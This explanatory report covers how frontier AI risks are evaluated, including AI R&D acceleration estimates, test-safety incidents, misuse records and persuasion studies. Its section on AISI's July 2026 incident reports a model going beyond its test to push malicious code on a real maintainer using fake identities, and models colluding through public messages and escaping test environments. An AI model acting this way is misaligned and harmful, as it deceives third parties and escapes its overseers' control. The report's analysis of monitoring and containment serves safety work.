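The survey's wording may have pushed the answers down. Anthropic named the survey after ASL-4, a stricter level of safeguards, and told staff at the start that it was a main input to ruling that level in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered this a minor problem and asked for more neutral wording.

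Five of the sixteen people did not choose the lowest option at first. Anthropic contacted them and said they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had applied strong pressure. But Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk, so any misunderstanding that made the risk look lower would have stayed in the results.

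Anthropic counted one of the five as a "no", although that person never gave a direct answer. Only fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up.

METR considered the small sample another minor weakness. If sixteen randomly chosen people all say no, up to 17% of their colleagues could still disagree, at 95% confidence. Surveying 160 people would have narrowed that range, but it would not have fixed the answer options or made the respondents better calibrated.

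Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, but AI could speed up progress enormously without doing so, and no survey could close that gap in the argument. METR gave the example of AI systems that do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people choose the overall direction. METR also wanted Anthropic to argue explicitly for using AI research as an early proxy for research in other fields. It thought this was probably right, but Anthropic hadn't shown that dangerous automation would come later in, for example, weapons research.

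METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence. Its own tests suggested that the model lacked the ability, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating an important field. This is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but a developer deciding whether to release a new model doesn't yet have months of public use to examine.

METR updated its review expecting Anthropic to state that one person had not answered directly and to specify that the survey asked about "modest" improvements to scaffolds and tools. With those corrections, METR no longer objected to how Anthropic presented the evidence, but it kept its main criticisms of the reasoning. Anthropic's current policy does cover the case METR described, because a doubling in the rate of AI progress can cross the threshold even if people still direct the research.

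### Measuring the pace of progress

If models can saturate any fixed set of tasks, a developer can instead measure how fast its models are improving. Anthropic gives an example of what doubling that rate would mean. Suppose that in a normal year, AI developers use three times as much computing power as the year before and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold improvement. At double the rate, one year would bring two years' worth of progress, or an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

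This is different from doubling researchers' productivity, since twice the work doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, makes a related argument about code, in a personal analysis that some colleagues dispute. If researchers also have to do other work that AI doesn't speed up, that work limits how much they gain from faster coding. For someone who spends a share c of their time coding and codes s times as fast with AI, the overall gain is:

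$$\text{Speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-c) + c/s}$$

If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times as fast, the researcher works about 1.8 times as fast overall. Even instant coding could only double the researcher's speed. The amount of code a company writes is therefore a poor guide to how fast its research is going.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

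METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz thought the August report as a whole conceded several objections without changing its conclusions.

METR then made its own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), using internal data that Anthropic mostly kept out of the published version. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures, which come from an index of benchmark scores:

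| Method | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

A threshold of two falls well inside these ranges, so the index can't show whether Anthropic has crossed it. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure.

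The cause of the acceleration also matters, because a company could speed up by hiring people or buying more chips. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI, rather than 1.9 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

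Lorica also points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Such an index can stay useful longer than any single benchmark because developers can keep adding harder ones. But it still needs benchmarks that models haven't saturated, and it leaves out the ambiguous work that Anthropic's staff said Opus 4.6 did badly. It also shows changes of pace late, since nobody can measure them until several new models exist. In its earlier review, METR had recommended that Anthropic also report leading indicators, such as the efficiency of its algorithms and its spending on research.

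### OpenAI's record of its agents at work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company studies the tasks its researchers actually give to coding agents, which are models that write and run code over many steps. An automated classifier judges whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI groups the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed.

OpenAI published new figures under the same main title in November. In October, its agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, up from 23% in March, according to *Research acceleration* (2026). They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

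OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to do some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An intern works under direction, so this is compatible with a success rate below 50% on much shorter tasks done unaided. Over the six months before the September report, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group. The success rate for unaided work therefore understates what researchers and agents can do together, which is what matters for the pace of research.

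The success rate also depends on which tasks researchers give the agents. If they avoid delegating work they expect to go wrong, the rate will look high. If they give better agents harder work of the same length, the rate may barely rise even though the agents have improved a lot. OpenAI reported that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks over time, so its figures may understate the improvement.

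OpenAI's September success rates also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Suppose 30 of 100 tasks were uncertain and the agents succeeded on half of the other 70. The published rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 65%.

Other measures of use are even harder to interpret. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. Popular AI points out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) that this figure counts running time, not discoveries or better models. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. High-level planning was still a minimal part of its agents' output.

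### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

Epoch AI gave models work that its own staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and judged the results by the standards it applies to people. This method falls between a fixed test and observation of ordinary use. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the models had to gather context and use tools, which many benchmarks don't require.

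In October, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In November, Epoch AI published results for newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's general index of benchmarks. A developer that used only the index would have missed the 17-point difference.

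None of the six models tested in November met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

The models also rated their own output above better work by people. This limits how much they would gain from repeated attempts, because a model that can't recognise good research can't choose the best of fifty drafts. But a capable person could choose for it, so the weakness matters less when a team of researchers uses the model than when it works alone.

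Epoch's result is consistent with OpenAI's because OpenAI checked whether an agent did what a researcher had asked, while Epoch judged whether the work was as good as it would expect from its staff. An agent could fix a failed experiment in OpenAI's code and still be unable to plan a good study. Epoch's trial uses a small sample of work from one organisation that doesn't train frontier models, and the results have to be graded by hand. It shows clear weaknesses in current models, but it can't show how much they would speed up research at a company that trains frontier models.

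### Does real use come closer to the maximum?

For AI research, real use has a big advantage over most tests because skilled people spend months trying to get the most out of the models. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, according to the November report, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports up to $23,000 for the heaviest users. By comparison, Anthropic had budgeted about $50 for each attempt at its RNA design task. Real work also has no top score, because researchers can always give the models something harder.

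In the formula for maximum harm, this brings E′ closer to the full set of methods, at least for what today's staff know how to do. But it covers only OpenAI, whose researchers work within the company's security rules and share its computing power with many other projects. Someone who stole a model might have less computing power but fewer restrictions, and a government might reorganise a whole research programme around the model in a way that no company has tried.

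The way people use a model also hides some of its ability. If researchers never ask an agent to choose the next project, the record won't show that it can. A fixed test can check for that ability directly, and testers can repeat it with more compute and a different scaffold. Developers therefore still need to test models on work that nobody delegates to them yet, even if models eventually saturate those tests too.

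Developers also can't observe a model speeding up research until they are already exposed to the danger. They can test a model's knowledge of biology before any customer uses it, but the danger from automated research begins inside the company, as soon as staff use the model to build its successor. A developer that waits for its records to show a large acceleration will already have been relying on the model for months.

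## How does the danger of testing limit the tests?

The organisers of the treasure hunt could learn a lot by giving a volunteer the chatbot a week early and letting them look for the real token. If the volunteer found it, the organisers would know the chatbot was a threat, but they would have to bury another token and write new clues. They could have the volunteer hunt for a dummy token in a neighbouring park instead, which would be safer, but they would learn less.

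Testers of AI models have the same problem. They learn more when they run a model as an attacker would, with safeguards off, real tools and internet access. Under those conditions, a model that does something unexpected can harm people outside the test. In the summer of 2026, several organisations reported tests in which models had reached real targets.

### AISI's July 2026 incident

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test that compared an existing cyber range with a new one. AISI ran seven models on the two ranges, 122 times in total, in virtual machines separated from its other systems. It switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block hacking, and deliberately gave the models internet access. Both choices were common practice at the time. AISI wanted the models to work under conditions like those of a capable human attacker, who could download tools.

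In 10 of the 122 runs, a model acted against real people or organisations outside the range. AISI counted 19 such actions, most of them in one long series by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious case, the model tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

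AISI's totals imply the following rates for each model:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The zero in the last row is only mildly reassuring, because by the rule for repeated failures, 44 runs without an incident are compatible with a true incident rate of up to 6.6%, even if all five models behave alike.

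The models acted this way to solve the task. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the model to conclude wrongly that it could not succeed without going beyond the intended task. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards methods their operators would not allow, though some models broke the limits even with correct instructions. According to OpenAI's own account, published on August 4 (OpenAI, 2026), the prompt listed the networks the models could attack and named several systems they could not, but did not explain what they were allowed to do on the open internet.

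A test can show a model's limit only if it includes tasks the model fails, and AISI would expect the most trouble on those tasks. This makes it difficult to measure the maximum harm a model could enable.

Repeating a test also gives a model more chances to cause an accident. Even if only one run in a thousand went wrong, the 584 runs that testers need to cover an attacker with ten attempts would have about a 44% chance of including at least one accident:

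$$1 - 0.999^{584} \approx 44\%$$

The incident probably also made some of AISI's results harder to interpret. One model left public messages offering to work with other models on the same challenge, along with accounts and files they could reuse. Later models found and used them. Their runs were therefore not independent of the earlier ones, although the formulas for repeated attempts assume independence.

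The activity began on July 25, and AISI noticed it on July 28, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. AISI had no dedicated monitoring of the test as it ran. It had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

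### What AISI paused and changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. On October 1, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had finished the first phase of its security work, with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most testing.

AISI tightened its controls on internet access, which testers now have to justify instead of granting by default. It began monitoring tests in real time so it could flag or block actions outside the task. It also reviewed how it designs tests and their environments. Its incident report had called for testers to assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and to limit in advance what it could affect. AISI had also promised extra checks that a model can solve each task by the intended route.

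AISI's highest-risk tests were on hold when OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, so the pause reduced testing time during an important period.

### How OpenAI changed its tests

AISI connected its models to the internet deliberately, but the security company Irregular did so by accident while running hacking puzzles for OpenAI. Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access. OpenAI explains that a configuration mistake left the connection open, and that the puzzle's fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. A model broke into the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. Irregular paused the tests and reported related incidents involving other developers' models in the same environment.

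*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a review of security research, notes that Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models reached real organisations' systems from an outside company's test environment. Meta also disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system after an outside tester made a configuration mistake, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on the website of US Representative Lieu.

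In July 2026, during a test of OpenAI's models' maximum hacking ability, the models left their test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed that month.

OpenAI then stopped running its frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code and reviewed the paused work case by case. By August 18, it had allowed some of Astra's training and tests to continue, but a significant number of jobs remained on hold until they met the new security standard. It prioritized moving safety and alignment work into the new environments.

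OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for any job that runs code written by a model. It also designed its network controls so that breaking into one job or supporting service would not be enough to reach the internet or another internal network. It continuously uses its own models to attack these barriers in simulations.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring to every test that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Automated systems look for activity such as unauthorised access and attempts to defeat safeguards. When they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

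Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers, so testers with a fixed budget could do about 83% as much work as they could without monitoring. At AISI's rate of 5.4 percentage points per doubling, that cut would lower the success rate on hacking tasks by only about 1.4 points.

When staff stop a run because it looks dangerous, they may underestimate what the model can do. Suppose a model succeeds in 30 of 100 runs, fails in 60, and does something alarming enough in the other 10 that staff stop them. Had those 10 runs continued, the success rate could have been anywhere from 30% to 40%. The stopped runs are also likely to include the model's most aggressive methods, which matter a lot for estimating the worst case.

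Outside testers will probably face similar controls. In early August, OpenAI said it would review how it handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards in outside tests. It also promised to recommend security controls to partners that run higher-risk tests of Astra.

### What a test without internet access can no longer show

Security experts told Alspach (2026) that testers may need to completely disconnect the models with the strongest hacking abilities from the internet (*Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*). By October, OpenAI had built offline environments for training and testing its frontier models, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

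Testers can replace some of what a model would find online, but each replacement leaves something out.

| Test conditions | What testers can observe | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Open internet | An attack that uses any online tool, service or person | Control over who might get hurt |
| Approved websites only | Attacks that use resources the testers expected | Methods that need other resources |
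| No internet, with tools stored locally | Attacks inside a copied network | Real people, outside services and new information |
| Another AI model simulates everything | What the model tries to do | Whether it would work in reality |

An attacker's model might search online for a rarely used program or read about a flaw published that morning. Testers can store thousands of useful programs and documents on a local computer, but they have to guess what the model will need, and the model may fail because of something they left out. In the formula for maximum harm, cutting off internet access removes some methods from E′ and can also remove scenarios from S′, such as an attack that depends on deceiving a software project's maintainer.

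AISI's incident happened to test such a scenario. It showed that Mythos 5 could research a real person, invent identities and keep up a deception without instructions to do so. AISI had never seen a model target real people in this way. No offline range could have shown how a real maintainer would respond. But AISI had not designed the run to measure deception, and one maintainer's refusal is weak evidence of how often the same approach would succeed with others.

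An offline test can still confirm that a model has an ability. Both Astra models took over the Zero Energy network that AISI built, without internet access. But nobody knows whether GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed, would have succeeded if it could have looked things up.

A full simulation is safer still. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI used a language model to simulate an entire cyber test, including the results of the tested model's commands, so that nothing could affect the real world. AISI could therefore safely switch off Astra's cyber classifiers. Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in these simulations more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 had, and sometimes invented identities to deceive developers.

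This is useful evidence about what Astra tends to do, but much weaker evidence about what it could achieve, because another model made up the responses to its actions. A simulated developer might believe a message that a real one would recognise as fraud, and simulated software might accept code that would crash on a real machine.

### Why biological tests use harmless stand-ins

Testers can't make a copy of a dangerous pathogen that is both realistic and harmless.

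The most direct test would be to try to make a weapon with the model's help, but the law rules this out. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing biological weapons, and many countries also make it a crime for individuals. The treaty allows work with dangerous agents for protective and other peaceful purposes, so a government laboratory can study a pathogen to develop a vaccine. An AI developer that made a weapon to see whether its model could help would have a hard time claiming that exception. US laboratories also have to register with the government before holding the most dangerous pathogens.

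Even a legal experiment could infect laboratory workers or people outside. AISI could stop its runs and isolate the machines in about an hour, but nobody can recall a virus once it has started to spread.

A test can be dangerous even if nobody handles a pathogen, because a successful one would produce instructions for a weapon. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes an example from chemistry. Researchers at a US drug company had software that normally avoided toxic molecules, and as a thought exercise they had it look for them instead. In less than six hours it produced 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and others that it predicted would be more toxic than known chemical weapons. The researchers didn't make any of the molecules, so they never found out how many of the predictions were right, but they still had a list of possible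 weapons that they needed to keep secure.

Testers therefore use safe substitutes, such as the harmless virus in Active Site's trial or the virus shells in Dyno's task. Many basic laboratory skills are the same whether a virus is harmless or dangerous, so a novice who can't produce the harmless one probably can't produce the dangerous one either. Substitutes are less useful for novel weapons, because the main question is whether the new agent would be dangerous, and testers can't learn that from a harmless one.

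For that question, developers rely on experts who review written plans. Suppose 5% of a model's plans would work, and the experts approve 70% of the workable plans and 20% of the others. Then only about 16% of the approved plans would work, and so would about 2% of the rejected ones. In the treasure hunt, the organisers could check their judges by following each plan and digging. Nobody can carry out the biological plans to see how often the experts are wrong, so a real tester doesn't know the numbers this calculation needs.

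### Nuclear tests in classified settings

Secrecy also limits tests of what a model knows about nuclear weapons. Someone without access to classified information may not know whether a model's advice about building a weapon is correct. An official with access would know, but often can't tell the developer which answers were right, because doing so could reveal a secret.

Developers can test only part of the weapons development process on their own. In 2024, OpenAI wrote nuclear and radiological questions for its o1 model without classified information, and said this limited its ability to assess some steps. It added that a full assessment would require working with the US Department of Energy.

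Anthropic has done this kind of work with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of that department responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. The agency began testing Anthropic's Claude models in a classified setting in 2024, but the detailed results are not public. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that the two had also built a classifier that tells worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. The agency supplied a list of warning signs it could safely share, and Anthropic made up conversations to test the classifier on. It sorted 96% of them correctly in preliminary tests.

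This arrangement let the government use its knowledge without giving Anthropic weapons secrets. However, the 96% measures a safeguard, so it doesn't show how much the model could help a state that already has nuclear scientists and material, which is probably the worst case. The classified tests may have examined this, but outsiders can't tell.

OpenAI has also worked with AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. CAISI has arranged voluntary pre-release tests of models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, although Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was unclear what standards the agency would use.

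National security concerns can also determine who gets to test a model. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until US authorities had tested them, according to a *Politico* report described in Kelly (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

### Should testers create the most dangerous version of a model?

Some of the most informative tests require a developer to first make its model more dangerous, by removing refusals or training it for harmful tasks. People disagree about whether the information is worth the risk.

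The argument for loosening the limits on tests is that attackers won't observe them. If every test is offline, monitored and confined to safe tasks, a developer may discover the worst case only when somebody causes it. AISI makes a similar argument about its own incident, saying that it exists to uncover such behaviour so that people can deal with it before more capable models are in wide use.

The argument against dangerous tests is that the tester would create a danger that might not otherwise exist. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive had not agreed to take part in a test. AISI says that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on people's vigilance. If the model had been slightly more capable or the maintainer less careful, the test could have caused real harm.

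A version of a model that seldom refuses requests is more dangerous, and it is also more attractive to steal because a thief would not have to remove the refusals. The Compare the Cloud article *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* describes work by Louise Marie Hurel, Elijah Glantz and Daniel Cuthbert for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. They found that the security risks of giving outside testers access to advanced models, including exploitation by state-backed attackers, are poorly understood, and that there are no adequate common standards for managing them.

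One way to weigh the two arguments is to compare the harm a test could prevent with the harm it could cause. Let c be the chance that the result changes a decision, B the harm that the better decision would prevent, r the chance of an accident or theft, and L the resulting harm. The test is worth running if:

$$c \times B > r \times L$$

If B and L are equally large, a test with a 10% chance of changing the decision and a 1% chance of an accident is worthwhile. If the developer plans to use its strictest safeguards whatever the result, c is close to zero, and even a small risk of an accident is hard to justify.

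The argument for making a more dangerous version of a model to test it is stronger when attackers could make that version themselves. OpenAI ran its gpt-oss study before deciding whether to release the model's weights, and a release would have let attackers train the model in the same way. The argument is weaker when a developer keeps the weights private, because most attackers could then get the dangerous version only through a theft or a leak, and the test would increase the damage that either could do.

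Accidents in cyber tests are also easier to contain than accidents in biology. Australian government guidance from November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, covers tests run with a model's safeguards reduced or disabled. It advises testers to give models few permissions, use login credentials they can revoke quickly, and practise emergency shutdowns. It also warns against relying on instructions to the model or on the model's own safeguards, which a worst-case test may remove. No comparable controls would make it acceptable to produce a new pathogen just to measure a model's ability.

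The critics are right that these limits leave some of the worst cases unmeasured, but testers can lift the limits in stages. They can start with a simulation or an offline range and give the model more freedom only if the result of a further test could still change a decision. AISI did not need to connect Astra to the internet to learn that it could take over a well-protected network. Sol failed on the same range, which left more doubt about its abilities, so a further test with access to a few approved websites would have been easier to justify for Sol, even though it was the weaker model.

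## Which harms fall outside the tested scenarios?

A hacking test had to go wrong before AISI learned that Mythos 5 could invent identities and deceive a stranger. By watching how people misuse their products, developers also find harms they never planned to test for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes cases the company had disrupted since December 2025, grouped into seven areas. The table shows which of these areas have a capability threshold at the three main developers.

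| Area of recorded misuse | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Yes | No | Yes |
| Influence operations | No | No | Exploratory |
| Surveillance | No | No | No |
| Scams and fraud | No | No | No |
| Biological misuse | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conventional weapons | No | No | No |
| Illicit distillation (secretly training a model on another company's model) | No | No | No |

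Four of the seven areas have no threshold of their own at any of the three companies. In one surveillance case, a consultant for Mali's national security authorities used Claude to design software that could intercept communications on all of the country's mobile networks. In another, a religious-affairs intelligence unit in China had shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. In one influence operation, an advertising agency in France ran about 70 fake news sites and published at least 8,913 articles, switching political sides to suit its paying clients.

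Anthropic bans all of these uses and closed the accounts it found. It has also added classifiers to detect work on explosives and weapons.

The table shows that developers set no thresholds for much of the harm people already try to cause with AI. None of the cases is known to have caused harm that OpenAI would count as severe, so the table doesn't show that developers have overlooked a catastrophe.

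### Why recorded misuse is a biased sample

Suppose the organisers of the treasure hunt keep a log of everyone they catch cheating. Twenty people dig after dark, and a night patrol catches half of them. Another 200 people ask a chatbot for the answers at home, and the organisers catch one in twenty. The log lists ten cheats of each kind, although asking a chatbot is ten times as common as digging after dark.

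Anthropic's record has the same weakness, because it contains only what people attempted on Claude and investigators noticed. It leaves out anyone who runs a downloaded model on a private computer. Careful attackers are also harder to catch. In one case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the user split the work into small pieces across several sessions. Anthropic also chose which cases to publish, and says they are its most notable and novel ones rather than typical misuse.

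The record also contains little evidence about the strongest models. Only one published case, which involved distillation, concerned Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models. This may be because the safeguards on those models worked, attackers lacked access, or investigators missed some misuse. A record of past misuse also can't include harms that nobody has tried to cause yet.

Some cases may also look worse than they were. Anthropic's five biological cases involved working scientists, and the company does not claim they meant harm. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

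Even so, a single confirmed case proves that somebody found a way to cause harm that seemed worth trying. The record of such cases can add scenarios to S′ in the formula for maximum harm, but it can't show that S′ is complete.

### Many small harms

Most capability tests measure how one model performs on one task, or how much it helps one person. Some harms become visible only when the same thing happens to thousands of people.

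In one of Anthropic's fraud cases, a company in China ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as real people. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 people, and the apps charged users to keep the messages going. The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single conversation revealed the deception or the payments. A tester who read one of these conversations would probably have thought it came from a harmless companion app.

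Small losses meet a developer's definition of severe harm only if they affect a huge number of people. If each of the dating apps' 25,000 users had lost $40, the total would have been $1 million. At $40 per person, a fraud would need 2.5 billion victims to cause $100 billion of damage. This supports OpenAI's decision to handle such harms through other policies. But some of the deceived users had told the personas about serious illness or acute distress, so the harm was not only financial.

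### Several models and tools together

The dating apps used Claude alongside two other models and paid workers. A smaller model from another company suggested replies for the workers to send, and a third model edited the profile pictures. The workers, who accounted for about a quarter of the profiles, handled the live video calls that Claude could not make. Testing any one of these models alone would not have shown what the whole operation could do.

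People can also combine models to get around refusals. One of the biological cases involved a platform that gave researchers access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform's developer built a system that sent more permissive models the biology questions Claude would refuse. Claude's refusals limited what Claude contributed, but they didn't stop the researchers from getting answers from the other models.

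Distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers, is a slower way to combine models. Anthropic found that a model trained this way can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even if the answers contain little about those subjects. The original's safeguards don't carry over to the new model. A developer that tests only the original doesn't learn how much of its dangerous abilities somebody could copy.

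Testers could cover some of these cases by letting a model call other models as tools, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten models can fill three roles in 1,000 ways, and the list of available models changes every month.

### Slow social and political change

According to Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), much of people's protection from surveillance comes from the work it takes rather than from secrecy. A lot of personal information is already online, but somebody has to read it and connect the pieces. In the company's tests with invented social media accounts, a typical set of posts was 37,000 words long. Reading alone would take a person about two and a half hours, while Claude Mythos Preview produced a full assessment in about 11 minutes.

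A government that could watch everyone cheaply might gradually make people afraid to join a protest or talk to a journalist. No single test run would show this, because the harm would come from millions of people changing their behaviour over several years. There is also less evidence for slow harms like this than for fraud. The test and the case from China show that surveillance is getting cheaper, but they don't measure how that affects society.

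Developers' rules tend to give slow harms less weight. OpenAI's criteria prioritise harms that are immediate or impossible to remedy. Google cites the slower pace of harm from manipulation, and society's ability to defend itself, as reasons not to call for more costly security. Both positions make sense if people notice a slow harm in time to reverse it.

### How persuasive are models?

Of the harms that most developers leave off their lists, persuasion is the best studied. It can involve small effects on many people and slow political change. The results of two large experiments from 2026 seem at first to conflict on how dangerous it is.

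*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders across 18,978 conversations in four experiments. In three of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They were not told whether their partner was human. The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with an unrelated chat, and how much further AI moved it.

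| Human persuaders | Change in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Before their second attempt, they spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments was reliably more persuasive than the AI.

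The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones.

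In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

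### What happens in ordinary use

Participants in those experiments had agreed to a conversation in which somebody would try to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes and it covertly promotes a political view.

They built a chatbot similar to the popular commercial ones and had people use it for four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups for another eight weeks:

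- **Stealth:** The chatbot argued against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.
- **Control:** The chatbot had no such instruction.
- **Single conversation:** The chatbot had no such instruction either, but participants had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

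| Measure | Eight weeks of stealth | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval for the change in support | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |

The open conversation had about ten times the effect of the stealth campaign. The 1-percentage-point change in support is so uncertain that the true effect could be zero.

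The chatbot rarely had an opportunity to make its case on basic income, which it mentioned in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen a mention. Velez and colleagues then added economic news and suggested topics to the app, but 40% of the group still never saw one. The low number of mentions explains only part of the result, because a passing mention also has a much weaker effect than a conversation devoted to the subject. Among people who received the message because they were in the stealth group, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations.

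The campaign also had a drawback for whoever ran it, because participants in the stealth group were somewhat more likely to find the chatbot biased and somewhat less willing to keep using it or recommend it.

A determined company might build a more persuasive chatbot, since the researchers instructed theirs to be restrained and did not train the model to persuade. But other features of the study probably made persuasion easier than usual. Participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week, and few Americans have firm opinions about basic income.

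### How a small effect could change a close vote

Suppose 10 million people vote in a referendum, and 4 million of those inclined to vote no use the same chatbot. The company behind it secretly wants a yes. If eight weeks of stealth persuasion changes the vote of one in every hundred of those users, the number who switch is:

$$4{,}000{,}000 \times 0.01 = 40{,}000$$

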